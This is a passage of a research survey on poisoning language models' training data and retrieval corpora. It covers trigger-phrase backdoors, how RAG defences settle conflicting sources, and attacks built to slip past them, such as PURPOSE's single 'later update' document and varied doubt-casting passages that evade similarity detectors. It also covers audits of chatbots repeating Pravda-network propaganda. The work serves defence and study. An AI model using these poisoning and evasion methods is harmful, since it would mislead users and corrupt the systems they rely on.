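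Contradictions in training data and in retrieved documents can both split a model's probability between answers, but the replies may differ. A model with two conflicting passages in its prompt can quote both and report the disagreement. A model that learned the conflict in training has no passages to compare, so it may be more likely to give different answers in different conversations. The biography experiments measured next-token predictions, not full replies, and they don't show whether a model would hedge, waver or choose one answer firmly after the further training that turns it into a chatbot.

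The attack on a retrieval corpus is also easier to undo than the attack on training data. An operator can delete a bad document from the corpus and the next answer won't draw on it, but deleting the document from the training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

### How many training documents an attacker needs

One kind of attack needs only a small number of poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded random text, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

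The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their proportion when the researchers trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

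These backdoors produce gibberish only after the trigger, and users would notice it at once. They don't make a model undecided about a fact. Ordinary documents also provide little evidence against the planted behaviour, because they don't contain the trigger.

The number of contradictory documents needed to make a model less confident in a fact should grow with the number of true statements of that fact in its training data. If a model simply matched frequencies, 250 documents naming Tim Cook as head of OpenAI and 250 naming Sam Altman would give each man a probability of 50 per cent. With 250,000 documents naming Altman, the same 250 would give Cook a probability of only about 0.1 per cent. For a person or event that appears in only a few documents, a handful of contradictory ones might be enough.

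The timing of the poisoning could also matter. The language-switching backdoor gradually weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, even though that data didn't directly contradict it. A planted falsehood might fade faster if the later training data included the correct fact.

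## Defences that weigh conflicting sources, and attacks on them

When retrieved passages disagree, a system can either report the disagreement or settle it. Reporting it is honest when the dispute is real, but an attacker who planted one side may want that reply. Settling it avoids an indecisive answer but requires a rule, such as following the majority or preferring newer information, and a targeted attacker can write documents that the rule favours.

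The experiments below test defences on ordinary conflicts or targeted poisoning, not on confusion attacks, so conclusions about confusion attacks are mostly inferences from how each defence works.

### TruthfulRAG: entropy with and without evidence

Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, look for conflict by comparing how uncertain a model is with and without a piece of evidence. Their system works in four steps:

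1. The model breaks the retrieved text into short statements, each linking two things by a relation, and joins them into a graph.
2. The system selects chains of statements that bear on the question.
3. The model answers once from memory and once with each chain, and the system calculates the average token-level entropy of each answer.
4. The system keeps only the chains that raise the entropy by more than a set threshold, and the model writes its final answer from those.

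Liu and colleagues test whether Δ*H* = *H*(answer with *p*) − *H*(answer from memory) exceeds the threshold for a chain *p*. A large rise suggests that the chain contradicts what the model learned in training. They take this as a sign that the model's knowledge needs correcting, so their rule favours documents over memory.

With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy on four question sets rose from 68.6 per cent with ordinary RAG to 78.8 per cent with the graph and entropy filter together. The graph alone reached 77.4 per cent and the filter alone 76.4 per cent, so either part provides most of the gain. The tested models answered only 15 to 19 per cent of these questions correctly from memory, so a system scores well mostly by following its documents.

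The paper's worked example shows the danger of this rule. The question depends on which Mexican state contains Nuevo Laredo. The retrieved text placed the city in Sinaloa, which raised the model's entropy. The system therefore kept that statement and answered "Sinaloa". Liu and colleagues call this answer accurate, but Nuevo Laredo is in Tamaulipas, so the method overrode uncertainty that was justified.

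The paper doesn't test poisoning, but its filtering rule could turn a confusion attack into a targeted one. If a model has learned that Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the filter would discard a passage naming him, which should lower the model's entropy, and keep one naming Tim Cook, which should raise it. The filter may not behave this predictably, because Soudani and colleagues found that contradictory documents often lowered a model's uncertainty.

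### EvidentialRAG: support and contradiction as uncertain evidence

The system in *EvidentialRAG* is built to report disagreement. A small model, Llama 3 8B, reads each passage and scores how strongly it supports each candidate answer. If there are *M* candidates and *e*ⱼ is the evidence for candidate *j*, then

*S* = *M* + Σ *e*ⱼ, belief in *j* = *e*ⱼ / *S*, uncertainty *u* = *M* / *S*

With two candidates, a passage that scores 8 for Altman and 0 for Cook gives a belief of 0.8 in Altman and an uncertainty of 0.2. An irrelevant passage scores 0 for both, so its uncertainty is 1.

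The system then combines the passages one at a time. The conflict *K* between two sets of beliefs is the sum of the products of beliefs in different answers. The combined uncertainty is

*U* = *u*₁*u*₂ + λ*K*

where λ is 0.6 by default. The rest is divided among the answers according to their support. When the final *U* is below 0.35, a larger model answers directly. Between 0.35 and 0.65 it describes the disagreement, and from 0.65 upwards it declines to answer.

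The table below applies these formulas to passages that each give one name a belief of 0.8. The figures are illustrations, not results from the paper.

| Passages in the order combined | Final uncertainty | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Altman | 0.04 | Answers Altman |
| Altman, Cook | 0.42 | Reports a disagreement |
| Cook, then four for Altman | 0.02 | Answers Altman |
| Four for Altman, then Cook | 0.48 | Reports a disagreement |

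The last two rows contain the same evidence. Later passages can outweigh an early contradiction, but no passages come after a late one to reduce the uncertainty it creates. If the system combines passages in ranked order, one false passage in last place could make it report a dispute that four of its five sources don't support.

The published tests used CRAG, a benchmark that includes questions with ambiguous or contradictory evidence. On those questions, 34.8 per cent of EvidentialRAG's replies contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3 per cent for Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of what it retrieves, and 68.4 per cent for ordinary RAG. EvidentialRAG scored 51.2 per cent for "conflict resolution", compared with 35.2 per cent for Corrective RAG. Both EvidentialRAG figures are estimates that the researchers adjusted after people checked a sample of replies. On ordinary CRAG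 questions, EvidentialRAG was about as accurate as Corrective RAG.

The conflict-resolution score counts a reply as successful if it recognises the disagreement, summarises the competing claims and avoids an overconfident choice. It doesn't measure whether the system finds the truth. If a planted contradiction makes a reply indecisive, the reply could still meet all three conditions, so a successful confusion attack might raise the score.

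### Certifiably robust RAG: answering from isolated passages

Xiang, Wu and colleagues proposed certifiably robust RAG, or RobustRAG, in 2024. The model answers the question from each passage, or each small group of passages, without seeing the others. The system then combines these answers, for example by matching their keywords. "Certifiably" means the method guarantees a robust result if the attacker controls no more than a certain number of the retrieved passages.

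A simple vote shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages. Seven produce "Altman", one produces "Cook" and two produce no answer. An attacker who takes over two passages can at best move two votes from Altman to Cook, and Altman still wins by five to three. With three passages, the attacker can force a tie at four each. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead is more than twice the number of passages the attacker controls. The guarantee therefore depends on the genuine passages giving consistent answers as well as outnumbering the planted ones.

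In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2027) tested a short-answer version of the defence that takes the most common answer. For each Natural Questions item, they planted up to three passages supporting one false answer, and Qwen2.5-7B received five passages in total. Among questions where at least one planted passage reached the model, the defence cut attack success only from 58 to 51 per cent. It also cut accuracy on clean passages from 33 to 22 per cent.

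The attack succeeded 23 per cent of the time when the retriever selected one planted passage, 52 per cent with two and 59 per cent with three. Two planted passages can win a vote against three genuine ones if the genuine passages give different answers or none. The method's guarantee doesn't cover such cases, so this doesn't refute it.

Isolation should help against asserted conflict, although these experiments didn't test that. A document that falsely claims the sources disagree can influence only the answer the model draws from that document, so the other passages still produce "Altman", which wins the vote. But real contradictions could produce a tie if they equal the number of passages supporting the correct answer, and choosing a single winner would hide a legitimate difference, such as the birth years of two men named Michael Jordan.

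### PURPOSE, an attack on conflict resolution

AstuteRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training before weighing it against the retrieved passages. The model can therefore easily reject a planted document that flatly contradicts both that information and the genuine passages.

The attack in *PURPOSE* uses a single document that accepts the established facts and presents the false answer as the result of a later development, which avoids an open contradiction. The attacker can't see which passages the system will retrieve, so they use a public language model to estimate what the system will treat as settled.

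The researchers tested five models on 100 questions from each of three sets, with one planted document per question. Against AstuteRAG, PURPOSE succeeded 38.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 23.7 per cent for PARADOX, the best earlier attack, and 8.6 per cent for PoisonedRAG. PURPOSE's success rate varied widely by model, from 72 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B to 14 per cent with GPT-5.2. PARADOX did better on GPT-5.2, at 20 per cent.

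The attack also worked on questions whose answers don't change. On Natural Questions with AstuteRAG, it succeeded for 40 per cent of these questions and 34 per cent of those about changeable facts.

The next table compares the defences under PURPOSE. The figures are percentages averaged over the five models and three question sets, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding. FaithfulRAG checks retrieved facts against the model's own knowledge.

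| System | Accuracy without attack | Supports only the correct answer | Treats both as plausible | Supports only the false answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 20 | 2 | 74 | 4 |
| AstuteRAG | 89 | 58 | 2 | 36 | 3 |
| FaithfulRAG | 74 | 18 | 1 | 78 | 3 |
| MADAM-RAG | 59 | 39 | 15 | 18 | 28 |

AstuteRAG was the most accurate system with and without the attack, while FaithfulRAG gave no protection. MADAM-RAG, in which agents debate the separate documents, produced the fewest replies that gave only the false answer but far more that treated both answers as plausible, so the debate in effect turned some targeted attacks into confusion attacks.

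MADAM-RAG's accuracy seems to fall only from 59.1 to 54.3 per cent under attack because the published measure counts a reply as correct if it treats both answers as plausible. If those replies are not counted as correct, accuracy under attack is 39.1 per cent. The same replies also count as successful attacks, and they make up nearly half of PURPOSE's 32.8 per cent success rate on this system. The 28 per cent of replies that supported neither answer are harder to attribute to the attack, because MADAM-RAG also failed often on clean documents.

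One of the printed replies shows how a debate can end in indecision. The question was when the first underwater cable was laid beneath the English Channel, and the correct answer is 1850. Four agents defended 1850, while the agent with the planted document argued for 1851 by redefining what counts as a successful cable. The final reply listed both years as correct, depending on the meaning of "laid". The majority did not decide the answer, perhaps because MADAM-RAG also has to handle questions with several valid answers.

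### Doubt in support of a false answer

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) plant several differently written passages that support one false answer. They also plant a passage that casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer, then endorses the false one instead of leaving the question open.

To measure the effect of the doubting passage, they compared this set with one of the same size in which every passage simply supported the false answer. Including the doubting passage raised average attack success from 45.5 to 52.8 per cent with two planted passages, and from 57.4 to 64.7 per cent with five. These averages cover two question sets, three open models, and ordinary RAG plus eight defences.

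The rest of the attack's advantage comes largely from varied writing. Two of the defences, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, look for clusters of similar passages. The table shows attack success on HotpotQA, averaged over the three models, when the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
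| AstuteRAG | 48% | 63% |
| RobustRAG, keyword version | 68% | 70% |

RobustRAG did badly against both attacks because planted passages could fill every slot and win any vote. AstuteRAG's 48 per cent against PoisonedRAG, compared with an average of 8.6 per cent with one planted passage, also shows how much its protection depends on genuine passages reaching the model. However, the two figures come from different models.

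Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and omitted the correct one. A reply that named both counted as a failure, so it is impossible to tell whether the doubting passage also produced hesitation. A confusion attacker wouldn't need the passage's final endorsement, but the researchers didn't test a version without it.

### Would contradictory passages escape detection?

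Several planted passages that support the same false answer tend to resemble each other. Li and colleagues use this resemblance in a detector called CoordGuard. For each pair of retrieved passages, it calculates

*W*ᵢⱼ = *S*ᵢⱼ × min(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ)

where *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the passages and *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are their similarities to the question. A pair gets a high score only if the passages are close to each other and both are close to the question. CoordGuard links the pairs whose scores stand out, finds the groups this creates, and removes the group with the highest overall score.

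On Natural Questions, removing every group of similar passages cut attack success from 58 to 17 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on clean passages from 33 to 19 per cent because genuine passages about the same fact resemble each other. A more cautious setting, which acted only on unusually high scores, kept clean accuracy at 32 per cent but reduced attack success only to 33 per cent.

A test by Li and colleagues suggests that planting passages that contradict one another does not help an attacker avoid this detector. When each of three planted passages gave a different wrong answer, CoordGuard found a group for 94 per cent of questions, compared with 92 per cent when the passages agreed. The groups also had a higher average score, so the cautious setting might catch them as well. The detector evidently treats passages about the same question as similar, whatever answer they give.

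This doesn't show that CoordGuard stops confusion attacks. The researchers checked for only one of the planted wrong answers, whose frequency fell from 36 to 10 per cent, and didn't measure indecision. The detector also finds groups on about 90 per cent of clean questions, so finding a group is, on its own, poor evidence of an attack. In a confusion attack, genuine and planted passages would both resemble the question, and the filter might remove either kind.

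Removing the planted passages doesn't necessarily restore the right answer. On questions where the attack had originally succeeded, the model answered correctly in 21 per cent of cases after CoordGuard's filter was applied, still gave the attacker's answer in 12 per cent, and gave some other answer in 61 per cent.

Other detectors would probably respond differently to contradictory passages, though the studies here didn't test this:

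- **Voting on answers.** Several different falsehoods would split the attacker's votes, which helps the correct answer. Repeating one falsehood often enough to match the genuine passages would be more likely to cause a tie.
- **Filtering similar wording.** Chen and colleagues found that limiting overlap between planted passages raised the share surviving a filter from 43 to 90 per cent. Contradictory passages with little wording in common might survive too.
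- **Looking for unusual retrieval scores.** Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that compare how closely each passage matches the question. On HotpotQA, two of them caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none of 96 with five, when planted text dominated the results. A confusion attack leaves genuine passages in place, so planted ones might stand out more.

The systems with detectors for unusual scores declined to answer when the detector raised an alarm, so an attacker who only wanted to withhold information could do so by triggering the alarm.

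### Failures caused by defences

Dahal and Xiong propose recording four answers to every question, using clean and poisoned passages, each with and without the defence, and keeping everything else fixed. An ordinary success rate shows how many attacks still succeed, but comparing the four answers also shows which attacks the defence prevented and which new failures it caused.

One study tested Llama 3 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each. By simple text matching, the study's version of TrustRAG seemed to introduce as many successful attacks as it prevented. Reading the replies showed a net benefit, with 16 confirmed prevented attacks and only 6 new ones, in which the model endorsed a false answer it had avoided without TrustRAG.

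Warning the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse the false answer more often. The share of replies that did so, according to an automatic judge, rose from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions. TrustRAG cut the share to 11 per cent on HotpotQA and 7 per cent on Natural Questions. Because a cautionary instruction can make answers worse, it should be tested before use.

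Results on clean documents suggest that a defence might create vagueness even without an attack. Dahal and Xiong used a judge to assess whether answers to 200 clean questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions were correct. On HotpotQA, the judge's verdict was uncertain for 147 of TrustRAG's answers, compared with 80 of the undefended system's. On Natural Questions, the figures were 139 and 66.

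An uncertain judgement may mean that the judge couldn't assess the answer, not that the answer was vague. In a separate check, the judge agreed with human correctness labels on only 50 of 98 replies, with uncertain judgements counted as disagreements. Dahal and Xiong therefore draw no firm conclusion about the defence's effect on useful answers. Scoring commitment in all four conditions would show more directly whether a defence prevents confusion, causes it or replaces it with refusals.

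### Source provenance and limits on who can write

Provenance is a record of where a document came from and who added it. A system with this record could exclude untrusted contributors, give more weight to sources an operator has checked, or show users who makes each claim. These controls don't require the system to work out the truth from the passages alone.

None of the studies in this section tests such controls directly, but some results suggest what the controls could achieve. Dahal and Xiong found 90 Natural Questions items for which five planted passages had introduced the attacker's answer. When they removed those passages, the answer disappeared in 87 cases. Excluding the attacker's documents therefore works well if the operator knows which they are, as Dahal and Xiong did.

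Li and colleagues also replaced the passages that CoordGuard had removed with others from a pool that contained no planted text. On questions where the attack had succeeded, this raised the share of correct answers from 21 to 40 per cent. Replacing suspicious passages with ones from a protected collection may therefore be more useful than only deleting them.

Limiting how many documents each person can add would probably help less on its own. When Li and colleagues held the questions and genuine evidence fixed, an undefended system gave the attacker's answer 48 per cent of the time with one planted passage and 58 per cent with three. With the voting defence, the rates were 23 and 59 per cent, although the one-passage and three-passage tests used different questions. A limit might therefore work better combined with a vote, as long as an attacker couldn't avoid it by opening more accounts.

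Even a strict limit wouldn't stop attacks that need only one document, such as PURPOSE or the evasive documents in DEJA. Stopping those requires controlling who can add text to the index or reviewing new text before it enters. Open web search can't control who writes the pages, though it can restrict which sites it searches.

A provenance check also has to use records that the document's author can't alter. PURPOSE's document cites authorities for its false claim, and a reader or model may mistake the citation for confirmation. In one test on AstuteRAG, replacing named authorities with anonymous ones reduced attack success only from 61 to 54 per cent, so the model accepted many of the claims without a named source. *PURPOSE* recommends tracing a supposed update to its origin and checking when it took effect. An operator could apply the same check to a claim that experts disagree, by looking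 for the experts and reading what they wrote.

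## Doubt campaigns and evidence from public chatbots

A company may be able to keep its customers without convincing them that its product is safe. Smokers who are unsure whether cigarettes cause cancer have a reason to put off quitting. In 1969, the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson considered adding a defence of smoking to its advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the proposal stated, as quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" that linked smoking to disease in the public's mind. The proposal also presented doubt as a step towards persuasion, since the company would have a chance to give its own version of the facts once the public saw a controversy.

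Researchers obtained other industry documents from Congress, an anonymous source and the papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of papers on these documents, describes efforts to manipulate scientific research and avoid liability lawsuits. Doubt was still useful to tobacco companies decades later. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes companies arguing in court that everyone knew smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame, but also that no one had proof.

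A confusion attack would suit the same purpose, since a chatbot that replied "studies differ" would give smokers much the same reason to wait. It is less clear how strongly such a reply would affect readers. DiscourseFlip's user study showed that slanted answers can change opinions, but it didn't test answers that only report a dispute.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, the best-known alleged attempt to influence chatbots through web pages, promotes one side rather than spreading doubt. It is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced its administration to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. In *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’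 network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counts about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. It suspected the network of "LLM grooming", or publishing large amounts of text so that language models will absorb and repeat it.

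The evidence of intent is circumstantial. The sites have few human readers, and one of the English-language ones averages only 955 visitors a month. This may mean that they are aimed at chatbots, or only that they are bad at attracting people. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard treats the intent as confirmed. The nonprofit's researchers were more careful, writing of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

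The network's articles can reach a chatbot through web search, training data or other websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors used the sites as sources, so a claim could reach a model even if its developer had blocked the network. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the network's domains from the model's training data. NewsGuard points out that such filters have limits because the network keeps adding domains and the outlets it copies carry the same claims.

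### NewsGuard's audit

In the audit NewsGuard published on 6 March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false claims the network had spread. They used three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of the malicious requests included instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

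Of the 450 answers, 34 per cent repeated the false claim, 48 per cent rebutted it and 18 per cent did neither. When asked why the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim as fact.

The 34 per cent does not measure the network's influence. Only 56 answers, or 12 per cent, linked to its articles, and some of those answers rebutted the claim. Other answers may have drawn on the outlets that the network copies, or accepted the premise of the question.

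The scoring also makes indecision hard to find, because a hedged answer could fall into either of two groups. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer that repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution" as misinformation, but counts an answer such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a non-response.

NewsGuard counted hedged answers separately in a mid-2024 audit of Russian false claims. Of 570 answers, 152 stated the false claim outright, 29 (5 per cent) repeated it with a disclaimer, 144 (25 per cent) declined to respond and 245 rebutted it.

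NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. On 10 March 2025, four days after the audit appeared, it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations. This is a good reason to compare its counts with independent work, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Manipulation or a lack of good sources

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim. The table compares the two studies.

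| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Subjects | 15 false claims spread by the network | 5 claims from NewsGuard's audit, 3 widely debunked claims, 5 obscure claims |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Yes/no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Cited the network | 12% | 8% |
| "Reports conflict" counts as | Misinformation or non-response, depending on the wording | Not supporting the claim |

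The chatbots cited the network at fairly similar rates in both studies, but NewsGuard recorded nearly seven times as much repetition. The difference therefore probably comes more from the questions and the scoring than from how often the chatbots found the network's pages. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", whereas Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts by noting that some real users have agendas or false assumptions. That is reasonable, but an average over all three kinds of prompt doesn't show how often someone who asks a neutral question gets a false answer. NewsGuard also argues that later tests give different results because chatbots start to cite new debunkings. Its own report may have affected the April test in this way.

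Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They argue that if flooding the web had influenced the chatbots broadly, the network's pages should have turned up for all kinds of questions. The chatbots cited these pages in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims, 14 of the 160 about NewsGuard's claims, and 20 of the 160 about obscure claims.

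The averages don't show how concentrated the problem was. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), an appendix to the study, shows that Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the network and Grok-2 gave the other six. On three of the 13 questions, Copilot cited the network all eight times. The study didn't measure how many people ask such questions, but anyone who asked Copilot one of those three that day would probably have seen a link to the network.

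However, 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim didn't cite the network. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the 21 and never cited the network. Blocking the sites might have prevented few of these errors, though a model can also repeat what it learned in training without citing anything.

I don't think a data void rules out manipulation, because it explains why a search finds a planted page but not why somebody published it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may have targeted such voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their results are stronger evidence against the claim that sheer volume changes a chatbot's answers on every subject than against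 the claim that a few pages can influence its answer on an obscure one.

### Whether chatbots now decline less often

NewsGuard has repeated its audits with new claims. The table gives the shares it published, except for some rebuttal figures, which were calculated from the other shares. The first audit covered Russian false claims, the third covered claims from the Pravda network, and the rest covered false claims in the news more generally.

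| Audit | Repeated | Declined | Rebutted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 32% | 25% | 43% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| March 2025 | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31 per cent to zero in a year. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* links this to the arrival of live web search, which gave chatbots material for answering questions they would earlier have declined. Web search also gave outsiders a way to put text in front of the chatbots.

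NewsGuard emphasised that the repetition of false claims had almost doubled over the same year, from 18 to 35 per cent. But its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had put the rate at 20 per cent only a month before it reached 35. Each monthly audit uses about ten claims, so a few difficult ones can change the result a lot. The decline in refusals is the more convincing trend.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January. The 2026 figures are less complete because the public summaries of the January and May audits don't include how often the chatbots declined to answer.

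*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a July 2026 audit in which 11 chatbots repeated false claims favouring China 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. These figures exclude malicious prompts. When asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot rebutted the claim in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

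The chatbots did worse on claims about Taiwan than on claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local Taiwanese news, so much of what chatbots find comes from Chinese state media. Alyukov and colleagues had used a similar data-void explanation to challenge NewsGuard's earlier audit.

In August, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to rebut pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. These are hard failures with no sign of a poisoned corpus, but an investigator who didn't know how the chatbots normally behave could mistake them for the effect of an attack.

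The newest test is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard and published on 30 August. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), they put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The questions were all in English and based on false claims from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared since December 2025. The chatbots rebutted the claims about three-quarters of the time.

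NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the claim at all, so an answer that expressed some doubt without refuting the claim would not count as a failure. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries shown above search results failed more often. Google objected that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

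These audits suggest that Western chatbots declined to answer much less often in 2025 than in 2024. They don't show whether hedging has become more common, because the later audits don't report it separately.

### Answers that describe "conflicting reports"

In these studies, the result closest to a confusion attack is a small group of answers in the appendix by Alyukov and colleagues. Thirty answers cited the Pravda network without supporting its claim. Ten called the claim unverified, nine linked it to disinformation outlets or campaigns, and one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. The other ten presented the claim as one of a set of conflicting reports.

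Such answers treat a known falsehood as one side of an open question. They suggest that one-sided propaganda can produce doubt as a by-product when a chatbot also finds pages that contradict it. But these ten answers are only 2.4 per cent of the total, far below the soft-failure rates that DEJA's purpose-built documents produced in the laboratory. Even without the network, the chatbots might have found the same claims in the outlets it copies and described the same conflict. Blocking the network's domains from the search and asking the questions again would help show whether the network caused these answers.

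Alyukov and colleagues also compared repeated runs of the same question. Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported the false claim 17 per cent of the time, against 3 to 4 per cent for the other three chatbots. They cite an earlier study of older chatbots in which the figure reached 53 per cent. Again, there is no clean corpus to compare with, so the variation may be Gemini's ordinary randomness.

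The Pravda network shows one way that text from little-read websites can enter a chatbot's answers. It isn't a confusion attack, because it promotes the Russian government's position. None of the audits and investigations described here found anyone planting both sides of a question, or a false claim that sources disagree, to make a public chatbot indecisive. However, none of them set out to look for this, and most would have scored its effects as misinformation, a non-response or a harmless failure to support the claim.
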